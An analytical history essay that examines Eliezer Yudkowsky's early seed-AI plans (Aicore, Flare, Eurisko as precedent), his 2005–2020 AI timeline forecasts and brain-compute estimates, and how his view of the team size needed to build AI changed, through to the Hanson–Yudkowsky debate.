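Yudkowsky planned the route backwards from a complete seed AI, which he had named Elisson and described in *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998. On 28 April 1999 he thought he saw a direct path from an ordinary programming project to Elisson, and decided to write the *Plan*. The path has two product lines.

The first, Aicore, was a framework for adding reasoning to ordinary software. A programmer would write a "domdule" (domain module) for one subject, such as a company's cash flow. The domdule would represent the subject as data, detect simple facts about it, work out how they related to a goal, and generate designs to meet that goal. The shared core would supply planning, prediction and learning, so a skill learned in one subject, such as looking for anomalies, would carry over to others.

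The second, Flare, was the programming language. Flare programs would be written in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information, and other programs could attach notes to any part of the code. An AI reading the code could then record what a line was for as well as what it did.

Yudkowsky expected these tools to lead to a seed AI in roughly this order:

1. Aicore helps people to write and debug software. Businesses adopt it to save money, and volunteers and companies contribute domdules.
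2. Aicore becomes part of Flare, which gains "a certain amount of common sense". Copies of the AI around the world exchange what they have learned.
3. The AI learns to translate other languages into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code. It becomes a self-optimising compiler, able to read and improve every part of its own program.
4. A new version of Aicore learns to connect its own modules, which until then people have had to link by hand.
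5. A research team turns the best version into Elisson, explaining to it the reasons behind its design so that it can invent a better one.

Yudkowsky did not believe that the third or fourth step would set off the Singularity. He expected the result to be "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some new tricks, but unable to do scientific research. He also worried that the worldwide exchange might make all its easy gains in the first two days and then produce nothing of interest. The same limits stop an ordinary compiler from improving itself indefinitely. The missing element was a "fundamental spark of creativity", which he left to the last step, the vaguest part of the *Plan*.

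Very little of this existed. He had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no design fit to publish, and he apologised for promoting "vaporware", products that exist only in announcements. He called Aicore "simply an idea". The technical route outlasted the plan to build an industry. *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to the SL4 list in August 2001, still includes rules of thumb that improve one another in the background and an AI that eventually moves itself from Flare into machine code.

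### Source code as AI's natural domain

The business case and the route to self-improvement both depended on Yudkowsky's claim that source code is "the natural domain of AI", its "ancestral savannah". He argued that people have a visual cortex, a region of the brain that handles sight, but no "codic cortex" for programs, while a machine could have one built in. He compared a human programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel.

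This explains why programming is hard for people, but it doesn't show that it would be easy for machines. Still, a computer can run a program to test whether it works, and few other kinds of skilled work can be checked so easily. The commercial argument was better supported. By Yudkowsky's figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software cheaper to write would find buyers. He deliberately chose this "mundane" product over AI that would replace human experts, which investors had backed before and been disappointed by.

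He also saw that an AI that gets better at programming gets better at the skill it needs to rewrite itself. The claim about source code has no date and doesn't depend on Aicore or Flare, so it could prove right even if the schedule and the design were both wrong.

### What Eurisko showed

Yudkowsky's evidence that such a machine was feasible came from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including number theory, programming, the design of three-dimensional computer chips and the discovery of heuristics.

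Eurisko's most famous success was winning a 1981 tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design fleets of warships on a fixed budget. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the program stored each concept, such as an energy gun, in a box linked to related boxes. It designed ships, simulated battles, analysed the results, changed the fleet and repeated the process. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next tournament, but according to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, the program used the heuristics it had already found to design a new fleet and won again. The second win is more impressive because what the program had learned still worked under the new rules.

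Lenat credited the Traveller win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*. The commenter suspected that even 40% was generous, since Lenat was promoting his software, and thought that Eurisko had mainly done calculations too tedious to do by hand. According to LessWrong's entry, people also had to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every subject, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, an enormous database of common-sense knowledge.

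The *Plan* addresses that problem by having the industry's programmers supply the knowledge as domdules. But Eurisko gave no sign that a program with enough knowledge would go on improving itself. It supports the first step of the route, a useful program that reasons about several subjects, but provides little evidence about the last step.

Yudkowsky wrote that if Eurisko's source code were available, a thousand programmers would be playing with it. A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO* later found the lack of follow-up work baffling, and had found no one arguing that the approach was a dead end. The code turned up in November 2023, when White_Flame described finding it in a public archive of Lenat's old Stanford files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). Most AI researchers had moved on to other methods by then, so the discovery could not show what programmers would have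 done with the code in 2000.

### Scoring a target

In March 1999, Yudkowsky estimated that a seed AI was realistically due in 2020 and war before 2015. These dates imply that he expected the project to lose the race. The target was the date by which the project would have to succeed for humanity to survive, not a forecast of when it would.

The target rested partly on a deadline for nanotechnology, which Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, counts among Yudkowsky's clear failures. He quotes an essay, last updated in 1999, in which Yudkowsky wrongly guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, later published an essay, *Singularity, part 4*, that put working nanomachinery at 2030 or even 2040. Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected unfavourable examples and that Yudkowsky was only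 about twenty. He still finds this one informative because, like Yudkowsky's later position on AI, it was a confident and unusual belief that a new technology would soon destroy humanity.

Yudkowsky has since declared everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. The *Plan* is therefore a poor guide to his present views, but it still shows what he predicted at the time.

The 2020 date for AI commits him to more than the target does. As a CRNS date, it assumes a world that carries on at the pace of 1999 without his project. He thought ideas from the 1950s had "crippled" academic AI, yet the date implies that academic AI would succeed within about twenty years anyway. His project never produced an AI and nanotechnology never arrived to help, so those two conditions held. But companies came to spend far more on AI than they had in 1999, which should have brought the date forward.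 The absence of a seed AI in 2020 therefore counts against the estimate more heavily than it would have at the old pace.

How heavily the 2020 forecast counts against Yudkowsky depends on what he meant by a single year. If 2020 was a midpoint, like his 2012 for nanotechnology, he gave AI an even chance of arriving later, and a delay of a few years would be a small error. He gave no range, so it is unclear whether he meant it that way. The condition he attached does little to excuse the forecast, because in March 1999 he had called 2020 "the most realistic estimate" for a seed AI's transcendence without any condition.

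## The Institute's founding estimate: between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had made 2010 a target and warned that it was not the most likely date. By 2001 the Institute was predicting that the final stage of its seed AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". This was a stronger claim, because it made 2010 one of the two most likely dates and concerned the Institute's own program rather than AI in general.

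### Where the estimate comes from

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel dates the statement to 2001. He quotes it as evidence that Yudkowsky once gave his small team a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2010. Messages on the Extropians list fit that date. Jim Fehlinger had noticed that the predicted year kept moving, and on 17 January 2001 Yudkowsky told him not to count on escaping his mortgage, because "the range still goes up to 2020". Yudkowsky was therefore using the range within six months of the Institute's founding, and he gave the same one a year later.

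In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (2002), Yudkowsky announced that two new pages on the Institute's site had replaced "An Introduction to the Singularity", which was by then outdated and offline. Some people who quote the estimate keep more of its caution than others. The website Boys Who Cried AI quotes Yudkowsky as guessing at the dates, while Garfinkel's shorter quotation contains no mention of guessing. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who collected Singularity predictions, listed Yudkowsky's as 2005, the early end of the range.

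Yudkowsky discussed funding, which neither quotation mentions, at about the same time. In a 2001 version of "Staring into the Singularity", he wrote that he had a target date and did not "project" one. He would like the Singularity to occur in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving it through AI if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. He added that the Institute would like to finish in about 2008.

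So 2008 was a year in which the Institute both hoped and expected to finish. Another difficulty is that the Institute never had anything close to $100 million a year. In the winter of 2005–06, according to Timelines, it raised $100,000 from donors, and the investor Peter Thiel matched it. At that rate of spending, the combined $200,000 would have lasted less than a day.

Yudkowsky attached the hundred-million budget to 2005, the most ambitious date, and repeated the range in January 2002 without any condition. The fairest reading is that the Institute expected to raise whatever it needed, so that expectation was part of the forecast and could also be wrong. If the whole range did assume such a budget, nobody ever tested the forecast.

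### How Yudkowsky made the range

Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015. He had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that the Singularity didn't seem very likely to come before or after that range.

Yudkowsky gave no probability for either range. The ranges end in the same years as his 65% and 95% ranges for nanotechnology in the *Plan* and begin only slightly later. If he meant them in the same way, he was about two-thirds sure of 2008 to 2015 and nearly certain of 2005 to 2020, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. The outer years, 2005 and 2020, also match the hoped-for date and the CRNS date he had given in September 1999. His later account mentions neither parallel.

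The Institute's two most likely years, 2008 and 2010, both fall in the first half of its 2005 to 2020 range. A forecast for a difficult project should put the most likely dates early in the range, because the work can finish only a few years ahead of schedule but can overrun by decades. A project begun in 2001 would take nine years if it finished in 2010 and nineteen if it finished in 2020, so the Institute was allowing for its schedule to roughly double, but not for much more.

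A weakness of widening a guess in this way is that the forecaster judges later dates by the same understanding of the work that produced the guess. If that understanding leaves out a whole stage, 2025 will seem too late for the same reason that 2010 seemed about right. Yudkowsky was surer of the late end than the range implies. He told Fehlinger that 2025, once his own estimate, was now "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on it.

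### A design for a cluster of ordinary computers

Fehlinger had suggested that Yudkowsky might have chosen the new date of 2008 because he expected either a software breakthrough on machines slightly better than those of the day or a radically new kind of hardware. Fehlinger guessed it was the software breakthrough but hoped it was the hardware, although he doubted that new hardware could be in cheap, reliable production by then.

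His guess was right. Yudkowsky said his main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary PCs linked to work on one problem together.

Yudkowsky put what he had figured out into a second version of his design document, "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he rushed out in May 2000 and expanded that September. Timelines records that this version was one of his reasons for declaring much of the *Plan* obsolete. The document described itself, in a passage Garfinkel quotes, as the first serious attempt to design an AI that could become smarter than people. Garfinkel suspects that it hasn't held up well, because he knows of no promising work that builds on it, but he says he only skimmed it.

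*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) later set out the theory more fully, dividing a mind into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky also explained why programmers might have an easier job than evolution did. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it produced many complex, specialised abilities before it produced general intelligence. Human designers could instead begin with crude versions of all the necessary parts, already fitted together into a "complete but imbecilic mind". Any intelligence this mind had would help to build the rest.

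On this theory, the Institute had to write only the least capable mind that could usefully help to improve itself, not a human-level one, and that mind might well run on modest hardware. The argument is sensible but incomplete, because it leaves open how capable the mind would have to be, and the date depends on that. Eurisko, the nearest existing example, had needed people to supply its concepts for every new subject.

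In April 2002, three months after repeating the 2005–2020 range, Yudkowsky announced a draft of a paper in which he blamed AI's record of broken promises on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all intelligence. His own design had many interlocking parts, so he had a reason not to judge it by that record. But it was not yet known whether his diagnosis was correct, and in the same paper he gave designers a rule that points towards later dates: they should assume that the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks, even after allowing for the rule.

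### Slow neurons and the cut in computing power

His most technical reason concerned the computing power needed to match a person. He had cut his earlier estimate of 10^17 operations per second by three or four orders of magnitude, which gives between 10^13 and 10^14.

A simple count of the brain's activity gives roughly the old estimate. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain has a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that neurons run at 200 cycles a second. If each synapse performs one operation per cycle, the total is 2 × 10^16 operations per second, a fifth of the old estimate.

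He now argued that most of this activity only makes up for the slowness of neurons. In half a second, a neuron has time for about a hundred steps. A brain that must recognise a face or finish a sentence in that time has to do many operations at once in each step, including some that a fast computer would do one after another. He wrote that a spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power to run on a processor with 200 cycles a second.

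A running total shows how this can happen. Suppose one column of a spreadsheet holds 1,024 numbers and the next column keeps a running total of them. An ordinary processor needs 1,023 additions, one after another, which would take about five seconds at 200 steps a second. A large group of equally slow processors can finish in ten steps, or a twentieth of a second, by first adding each number to its neighbour, then combining results two places apart, then four, and so on. This method uses 9,217 additions in total, so an estimate based on counting them would make the job look nine times bigger than it is.

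So Yudkowsky's argument is right about the direction, but a factor of nine is much less than 1,000. To waste that much calculation, the brain would have to use a cruder method, such as storing an answer for every combination of fourteen yes-or-no facts and comparing all 16,384 with the case in front of it in a single step. A fast computer could check the fourteen facts in turn and do about a thousandth of the work. Some human thought may work this way, but Yudkowsky offered no measurement of how much.

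The proportion matters because some work has no such shortcut. Finding the edges in an image, for example, requires the same small calculation at every point, and a fast processor has to make all of them too. If work of this kind accounts for even 1% of the brain's activity, the total cannot fall by more than a factor of 100, however far the rest shrinks. A 1,000-fold cut requires that at least 99.9% of the brain's activity be compensation for slowness, and a 10,000-fold cut requires at least 99.99%.

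In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky argued that human general intelligence relies on the machinery of the senses, and that early AI researchers had gone wrong by leaving it out without a replacement. He allowed that a designer might find something simpler to fill the same role, so an AI might not need human eyesight. How much computation the simpler version would need was also unknown.

### What the cut does to the date

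Yudkowsky did not say how much of the move from 2025 to 2008 came from this cut, so the following reconstruction is not his. It assumes that computers would reach 10^17 operations per second in 2025. Each halving of the requirement then makes the date earlier by the time computing speed takes to double.

| Cut in the requirement | New requirement (operations per second) | Halvings | Date, if speed doubles every 18 months | Date, if speed doubles every two years |
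|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10^14 | 10.0 | 2010 | 2005 |
| 10,000 times | 10^13 | 13.3 | 2005 | 1998 |

With a doubling time of 18 months, the cut moves the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. That range matches the target in the *Plan* and includes the Institute's two likeliest dates, 2008 and 2010. The match suggests that the cut could have produced the new estimate almost by itself. It isn't proof, because Yudkowsky had already named 2008 in 1997, using a half-joking method unrelated to the brain.

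With the two-year doubling time he had used in "Staring into the Singularity", the hardware date falls between 1998 and 2005. In that case, computers would already have been powerful enough, or nearly so, and the arrival of AI would have depended only on the programming.

The table also does not distinguish between computers by owner. Yudkowsky was thinking of a cluster of PCs, which would be much weaker than the fastest supercomputers. If a PC of 2001 performed about a billion operations per second, a hundred of them would have fallen short of the new requirement by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At 18 months per doubling, such a cluster would become powerful enough between 2011 and 2016, and a cluster of a thousand PCs between 2006 and 2011. These dates are close to his real guess of 2008 to 2015, so his optimism about the hardware was consistent with his estimate of the brain.

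His confidence in that estimate is harder to defend, because a single argument had recently lowered it by a factor of up to 10,000, and a better argument could have raised it again. Restoring the old figure would have returned the forecast for AI to 2025, five years after the range ended.

His first two reasons were also less independent than they appear when listed. If most of the brain's activity was useful work after all, a human-level mind would not fit on a cluster of PCs, and the design would have to rely entirely on starting with a much cruder mind.

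### Faster progress and a different question

Yudkowsky also said that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. He said that cognitive science, commercial AI outside the Institute and "Singularity memetics" (the spread of the idea of the Singularity) had also moved faster than he expected, but to a lesser extent. He gave no examples.

Faster progress in cognitive science or commercial AI is a direct reason to expect AI sooner. Faster progress in nanotechnology is a more doubtful reason, because although it could speed up AI by making computers far more powerful, its main role in the *Plan* was to set the deadline for building AI. An earlier deadline would make finishing by 2008 more urgent but no more likely. Yudkowsky did not say which effect he had in mind.

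His last reason was that he had started asking a different question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to imagine that he would ever draw Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. Born in 1979, he could not have claimed a pension before 2041, so any date up to then, including 2035, would do for the first question. The second required the earliest reasonably likely date. Part of the shift from 2025 to 2008 may therefore come from the new question and not from any change in what he believed about AI.

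### Samantha Atkins's challenge

By the next day Samantha Atkins, who was not one of the two Atkinses who helped found the Institute, had objected. She asked where Yudkowsky had written up the design, where the development plans were, and how the Institute meant to fund and staff the project. She wrote that she was hearing extravagant claims for one of the grandest projects of all time without much substance behind them, and asked, "Where is the beef?" She called the argument about neurons an interesting theory but wanted evidence and peer review.

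Yudkowsky answered that he had said only that he *thought* he knew how to build the AI. This was a weaker claim than the one in his message of the day before, where he said he had "figured out" how to do it. He said he had never claimed to have written down the design, sketched the architecture, mapped out the stages of development, raised the money, hired the engineers or started work, all of which took time. As a sign of progress, he invited her to compare the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" with the second, especially its new section, "Time and Linearity". He said he was visibly closer to the "first line of code" than he had been a couple of years earlier.

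This is a fair reply to the complaint that Yudkowsky had not yet begun, but he concedes most of what Atkins was asking about. There was no finished design, no program and no staff, so the main reason for expecting AI around 2008 was Yudkowsky's own feeling that he understood the problem. Readers could check whether his drafts were becoming more detailed, but they could not tell from them whether the program would think.

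He told Atkins to write up the argument about neurons for a journal herself if she liked it, and he stood by his own best guess. That is a reasonable way to form a private opinion, and waiting for peer review would have left him with no estimate. But the Institute was about to ask the public for donations, and donors had good reason to want someone else to check a 10,000-fold correction.

Atkins also asked what the Institute was doing beyond writing papers, and how people with talent or money could get involved. Yudkowsky replied with a sequence of events:

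1. The American tax authorities grant the Institute tax-exempt status.
2. Yudkowsky's design becomes detailed enough for highly intelligent engineers to start work on it.
3. The Institute raises money from foundations or individuals, and finds engineers who are willing to join.
4. It hires them, and work starts.

He didn't say how long any of these steps would take. If the AI was to be ready in 2008, the Institute had seven years to complete all four and then build it. Any delay in raising money or finding people would leave less time for building the AI, which nobody had done before.

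Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried Yudkowsky's announcement that the Singularity Institute was now a public charity. The Singularity Institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001. Yudkowsky said it was then analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity.

Progress after that was slower, as the dates in Timelines show. The Institute formally began developing its programming language, Flare, under Dmitriy Myshkin in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality. He was still on the third step, twenty months before the earliest year in the Institute's range.

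## How few programmers a seed AI would need

In April 2003, Yudkowsky appealed for "extremely bright programmers", but he wanted only a few. Three years earlier, he had believed that building a seed AI would take an industry.

### From an industry to a private team

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky argued that a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. A team working alone would use up its resources on a few simple algorithms and on crude tools for making better tools. He expected open-source development, in which anyone may read the code and propose changes, to solve this problem. A good enough idea would attract new programmers to do the work and add ideas of their own, whereas in a closed team it would make more work for the same people. He ruled out venture capital partly because an investor would probably insist on private code, leaving the project with ten full-time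 developers when it could have had one developer and a thousand volunteers.

The Institute could start small because outsiders would do most of the work. Three part-time volunteers could begin with no money, though progress would be slow. Yudkowsky preferred two full-time developers, one to write Flare and himself to design Aicore. He thought this would take about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. The larger sum comes to $50,000 a year for each developer. But he wrote that the Singularity was unlikely to happen "with only two full-time programmers".

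Larger budgets would take the Institute further, although he warned that even the number of zeros was a guess.

| Budget | What it would pay for | How far it would go |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000–$12,000 | Legal work to set up a non-profit | Far enough to apply for grants |
| $100,000–$1 million | At least two full-time developers | The first few years of work on Flare and Aicore |
| About $10 million | Development teams, writers and an office | All of Flare and Aicore, given indefinite time, and perhaps a minimal seed AI project |
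| $100 million–$1 billion or more | Deep research, and AI development with no financial limit on its speed | "Definitely" to the Singularity, and perhaps before nanotechnological war |

Yudkowsky seems to have meant yearly budgets, because he checked them against the Foresight Institute, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999. He thought a couple of dozen people could probably reach the Singularity "given unlimited time". At Foresight's spending per staff member, they would have cost about $900,000 a year. Spending a hundred times as much would mainly make the work faster. Those two dozen people would also have relied on companies and volunteers around the world, so their number is not an estimate of how many people it takes to build a mind.

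The *Plan* treats insight and labour as separate needs. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that after the progress since then, one Drexler and another 0.3 Manhattan Projects would be enough, and he aspired to be the Drexler. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its height, so three-tenths of it would be more than 30,000. McCarthy was joking, but his proportions suit the *Plan*, in which one person might supply the main ideas and many others would do the work. Yudkowsky concluded from Lenat's papers on Eurisko that the chief talent for designing minds was a willingness to write every feature the program needed, however much work it took.

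By September 2000 he planned to use a private research team instead of a crowd. The team would design a seed AI in three stages, without open-source development. In less than a year, the labour he thought necessary had shrunk from an industry to one organisation, while the source of the ideas had stayed the same.

Dropping the industry did not yet commit Yudkowsky to a tiny team. In 2001 he still wanted $100 million a year for a reasonable chance of finishing in 2005, and that budget belongs in the bottom row of the table. At $50,000 each, it would have paid for 2,000 developers, though he may have wanted to spend much of it on computers. He later argued for a tiny team on a recruitment page called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer".

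### A few brilliant people

People who cite the page disagree about when Yudkowsky wrote it. Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, says only that Yudkowsky held the view it expresses by 2005. A blog post, *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), dates it to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24, and places it after the work on Flare. Other readers have recalled it as dating from about 2002.

The page probably dates from 2003, though late 2002 is possible. Yudkowsky compares his current theory with what was "currently online" in *Levels of Organization*, so he must have written the page after April 2002, when he announced that paper's draft. He also expects to write the AI in Java. That choice makes most sense if the Institute was already giving up on its own language, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003.

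On the page, Yudkowsky described a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the time the project takes, the number of people and how clever they have to be. He expected the Institute's theory to save time and let the project "get by with fewer people", but those people would have to be brilliant. He thought there might be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses" on tasks that could be separated from the deep problems. He never said how many people he meant.

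Theory can replace labour. For example, a programmer who wants a program that gives the day of the week for any date, but doesn't know how the calendar works, could look up every date and type in the answers. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so the table would need 146,097 entries, and a large team would finish it sooner than a small one. A programmer who knows the rule for leap years can replace the table with a few lines of code, and a hundred assistants would slow the work down. The example also shows why Yudkowsky wanted unusually able programmers, since almost anyone can copy dates into a table, but writing the short program or finding a mistake in it requires understanding the rule.

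However, a theory reduces the programming work only if it is correct. A programmer with the wrong rule for leap years will quickly write a short program that gives wrong answers. Outsiders could not judge whether the Institute had the right theory of intelligence, because the staffing estimate relied on an unpublished successor to *Levels of Organization* that Yudkowsky called "considerably deeper".

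The high standard also made the team harder to find. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew people who had understood *Levels of Organization* at the first attempt and still lacked the ability to work on an AI project. He said that much of the page was meant to scare people away, and that the right candidates would not need to read all of it. The page may have scared away suitable candidates too. When the Institute was recruiting some years later, it reported that more than one brilliant person had not contacted it for fear of not being good enough, and several readers said that the page had put them off.

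In 2017 the blogger behind *Yudkowsky and MIRI* asked Yudkowsky whether he would now retract the page or saw it the way a scientist sees an old paper that the field has moved past. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said it was more like the old paper.

### What the design left for people to do

The design documents suggest that the labour would be saved by having the AI learn what programmers would otherwise write by hand. In the *Plan*, Aicore could reason about a subject only if somebody had written a domdule for it. Yudkowsky already wanted the finished seed AI to learn new subjects itself, but he put that ability near the end of the project, after an industry had spent years writing knowledge by hand. In the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" and its successors, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and *Levels of Organization*, he instead planned to start with a complete but very stupid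 mind that would learn most of its knowledge.

He turned this into a list of tasks in August 2001. *Milestones for GISAI*, whose title abbreviates "General Intelligence and Seed AI", begins with two milestones:

1. The parts of the mind work separately.
2. The parts work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought.

Yudkowsky called a thought "choreographed" if the programmers chose it in advance, set up everything it needed, and then corrected the program until the thought ran from beginning to end. The machinery had to be general, with no special code for that one thought, even though the programmers had so far made it work only once.

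The later milestones show how the machine would take over from the programmers. The programmers first write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand. To recognise three balls, the program retrieves a remembered set of three and pairs each ball in view with a remembered one. If no ball is left over in either set, there are three. The programmers then write "four" and "number", in that order. Next they delete "three" and try to get the machine to form it again, at first with every step arranged for it and later unaided, in a simulated world where the concept is obviously useful. If this worked for numbers and then for other subjects, the programmers would not have to write the next thousand concepts themselves.

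Yudkowsky divided the project into three stages. In the first, people build a general intelligence, and any changes the program makes to itself are unintelligent, like Eurisko's. In the second, the program uses its intelligence to understand and improve its own design, and rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, people bring its skills up to the human level by a process that looks "more like teaching and less like programming". He thought this stage might take more human effort than the others but still go faster, because people would be explaining things to the AI instead of writing its code.

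The number of programmers therefore depends mostly on the first stage. The message lists 16 milestones for this stage and says that the last milestone involving concepts, in which the machine works out the concept of "number" for itself, would be extremely difficult. The list leaves out memory, the senses, the ability to tell a fact from a goal or a supposition, and some of the work needed before the first milestone. Yudkowsky guessed that a program well past the first two milestones, and already able to produce its own sequences of thoughts, might learn tic-tac-toe.

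He gave no times or staff numbers for any of this, so the list doesn't show that a few people could do it. His confidence came from his belief that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff. He wrote that his problem was not knowing whether all of them were necessary. If he was right, the remaining work was difficult engineering, and there might be less of it than he listed. But nobody had built any of the parts yet, and a design that seems sufficient on paper often turns out to lack something when people try to run it.

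### What the Institute built

The Institute started with a programming language, Flare. The Institute's developers registered it on the code-sharing site SourceForge on 20 July 2001, according to SourceForge's *Flare Programming Language* (2001). Four days later, KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) reported the launch and quoted Yudkowsky calling existing AI tools inadequate.

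The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) promised that Flare would let programmers solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other language. The document presented "annotative" programming as the next great step after object-oriented programming, which builds programs from units that each combine data with behaviour.

"Annotative" referred to the notes that people and programs could attach to Flare code. In LISP, a language long popular in AI research, an item's meaning often depends on its position in a list, so inserting one item can change the role of those after it. Flare would identify items by name instead, so adding a note would not affect the others.

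An AI could use those notes to improve its own code. Suppose one note marks a function, a small unit of a program, as changing nothing outside itself, and another holds a test of how well the function performs. The AI rewrites the function and runs it. If the new version changes something outside itself, Flare reports an error and the AI discards that version. Otherwise, the AI keeps it if it does better on the test. This is a real aid to self-improvement, although the AI still has to think of changes worth trying.

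The Singularity Institute admitted this in the same document, writing that nine-tenths of self-improving AI, "maybe ninety-seven hundredths", was cognitive science and had little to do with programming languages. By that estimate, a perfect Flare would have solved 3% to 10% of the problem. Yudkowsky also wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that Flare was necessary but had nothing to do with the milestones.

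When the Institute announced Flare, the developers were still working on the design and hoped to write their first line of code in late August, according to a project overview (Singularity Institute, 2001). The Institute thought it would probably start programming the AI itself before Flare was ready, in which case it would write the prototype in Python. The Flare website listed a team of five: Dmitriy Myshkin as project manager, Yudkowsky for specifications and architecture, a senior architect and two software engineers. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had wanted to hand the language over to someone else so that he would no longer be the limiting factor. Myshkin now led the project, but Yudkowsky was still writing its specifications.

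The *Plan* had allowed one to two years from the handover for a version of Flare stable enough for AI work. Counted from July 2001, the two years ended in the summer of 2003, and the Institute cancelled the project that year. An anonymous contributor to Tcler's Wiki, a site for users of the Tcl programming language, wrote that Flare had never won any support.

Yudkowsky had called the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project on his timeline. If five people could not finish it in two years, his estimates for the unprecedented parts needed a much wider margin. But the cancellation may also reflect a change of mind about whether the AI needed a special language. He later explained that he had settled on Java because it was fast, ran on many processors and had large companies to fix its bugs. He had also expected the program to be much larger than he later thought necessary,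 and by the time of this explanation he believed that AI was "not a coding problem".

The Institute does not appear to have reached even the first of its August 2001 milestones. It was still looking for programmers in 2003, and Yudkowsky later recalled that he had expected to begin coding "in a few years", adding a sarcastic "HAH!" In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a strategy document written before the Institute changed its name in 2013, it described a development team as something to build toward and did not assume that having one was the right course.

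Yudkowsky continued to rely on theory in place of labour. In a later interview, he mentioned programming only in passing. He said he intended to spend at least a year studying mathematics, then work on how a self-modifying system should make decisions, and then finish the theory, put it into a program and run the AI.

The Institute never assembled the few brilliant people it thought it needed, so it never tested its estimate of team size. But its plan also assumed that it could find and pay such rare people, and that assumption was wrong.

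### The brain in the basement

After both of the Institute's likeliest dates had passed, Yudkowsky still expected a small team to build the first self-improving AI. He described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In it, a programming team much like those of the day gains some deep new insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, and works in a basement until it has an AI clever enough to reprogram itself.

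This passage appears on page 436 of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), in the transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Garfinkel quotes it as part of Yudkowsky's 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, and others have also dated it to 2008. The blog posts from 2008 come earlier in the book.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that AI needed bright researchers who weren't forced to produce a progress report every two years, and that throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at the problem wouldn't solve it. He also said that the Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. The audience laughed, but the remark matters to any estimate of how many people a seed AI would need. If a dozen people in a basement built one using the published work of thousands of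 scientists, it would have taken more than a dozen people's labour.

Hanson thought the scenario greatly overstated the importance of insight. In one of his 2008 posts, he compared the hypothetical AI team with the group led by Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had the right ideas long before anyone else, a skilled staff and a plan for improving its own tools, but it never became radically more productive than other teams. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its members dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

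Yudkowsky had made nearly the same argument in 2000, when he wrote that no single project could build a mind and that open-source users would contribute ideas as well as labour. Flare's short history supports his earlier view. A few people had ideas for a language they thought would be far better than its rivals, but it never gained the community that might have finished and improved it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of the framework. Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor get far ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. One factor was what Hanson called "lumpy" design, where success depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. They disagreed about whether the design of a mind is lumpy. Yudkowsky expected intelligence to be more like a calendar program, where one rule produces nearly all the output. Hanson expected it to be more like a dictionary,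 where somebody has to enter the meanings of the words one at a time because no rule supplies them.

Yudkowsky began by observing that people don't know how difficult AI is. Everybody understands that building a star would be hard because it would take an enormous amount of hydrogen. But nobody knows how to build a mind, and he argued that people mistake this confusion for a measure of the work involved. This gives equal reason to distrust confident claims that AI needs many programmers and claims that it needs only a few.

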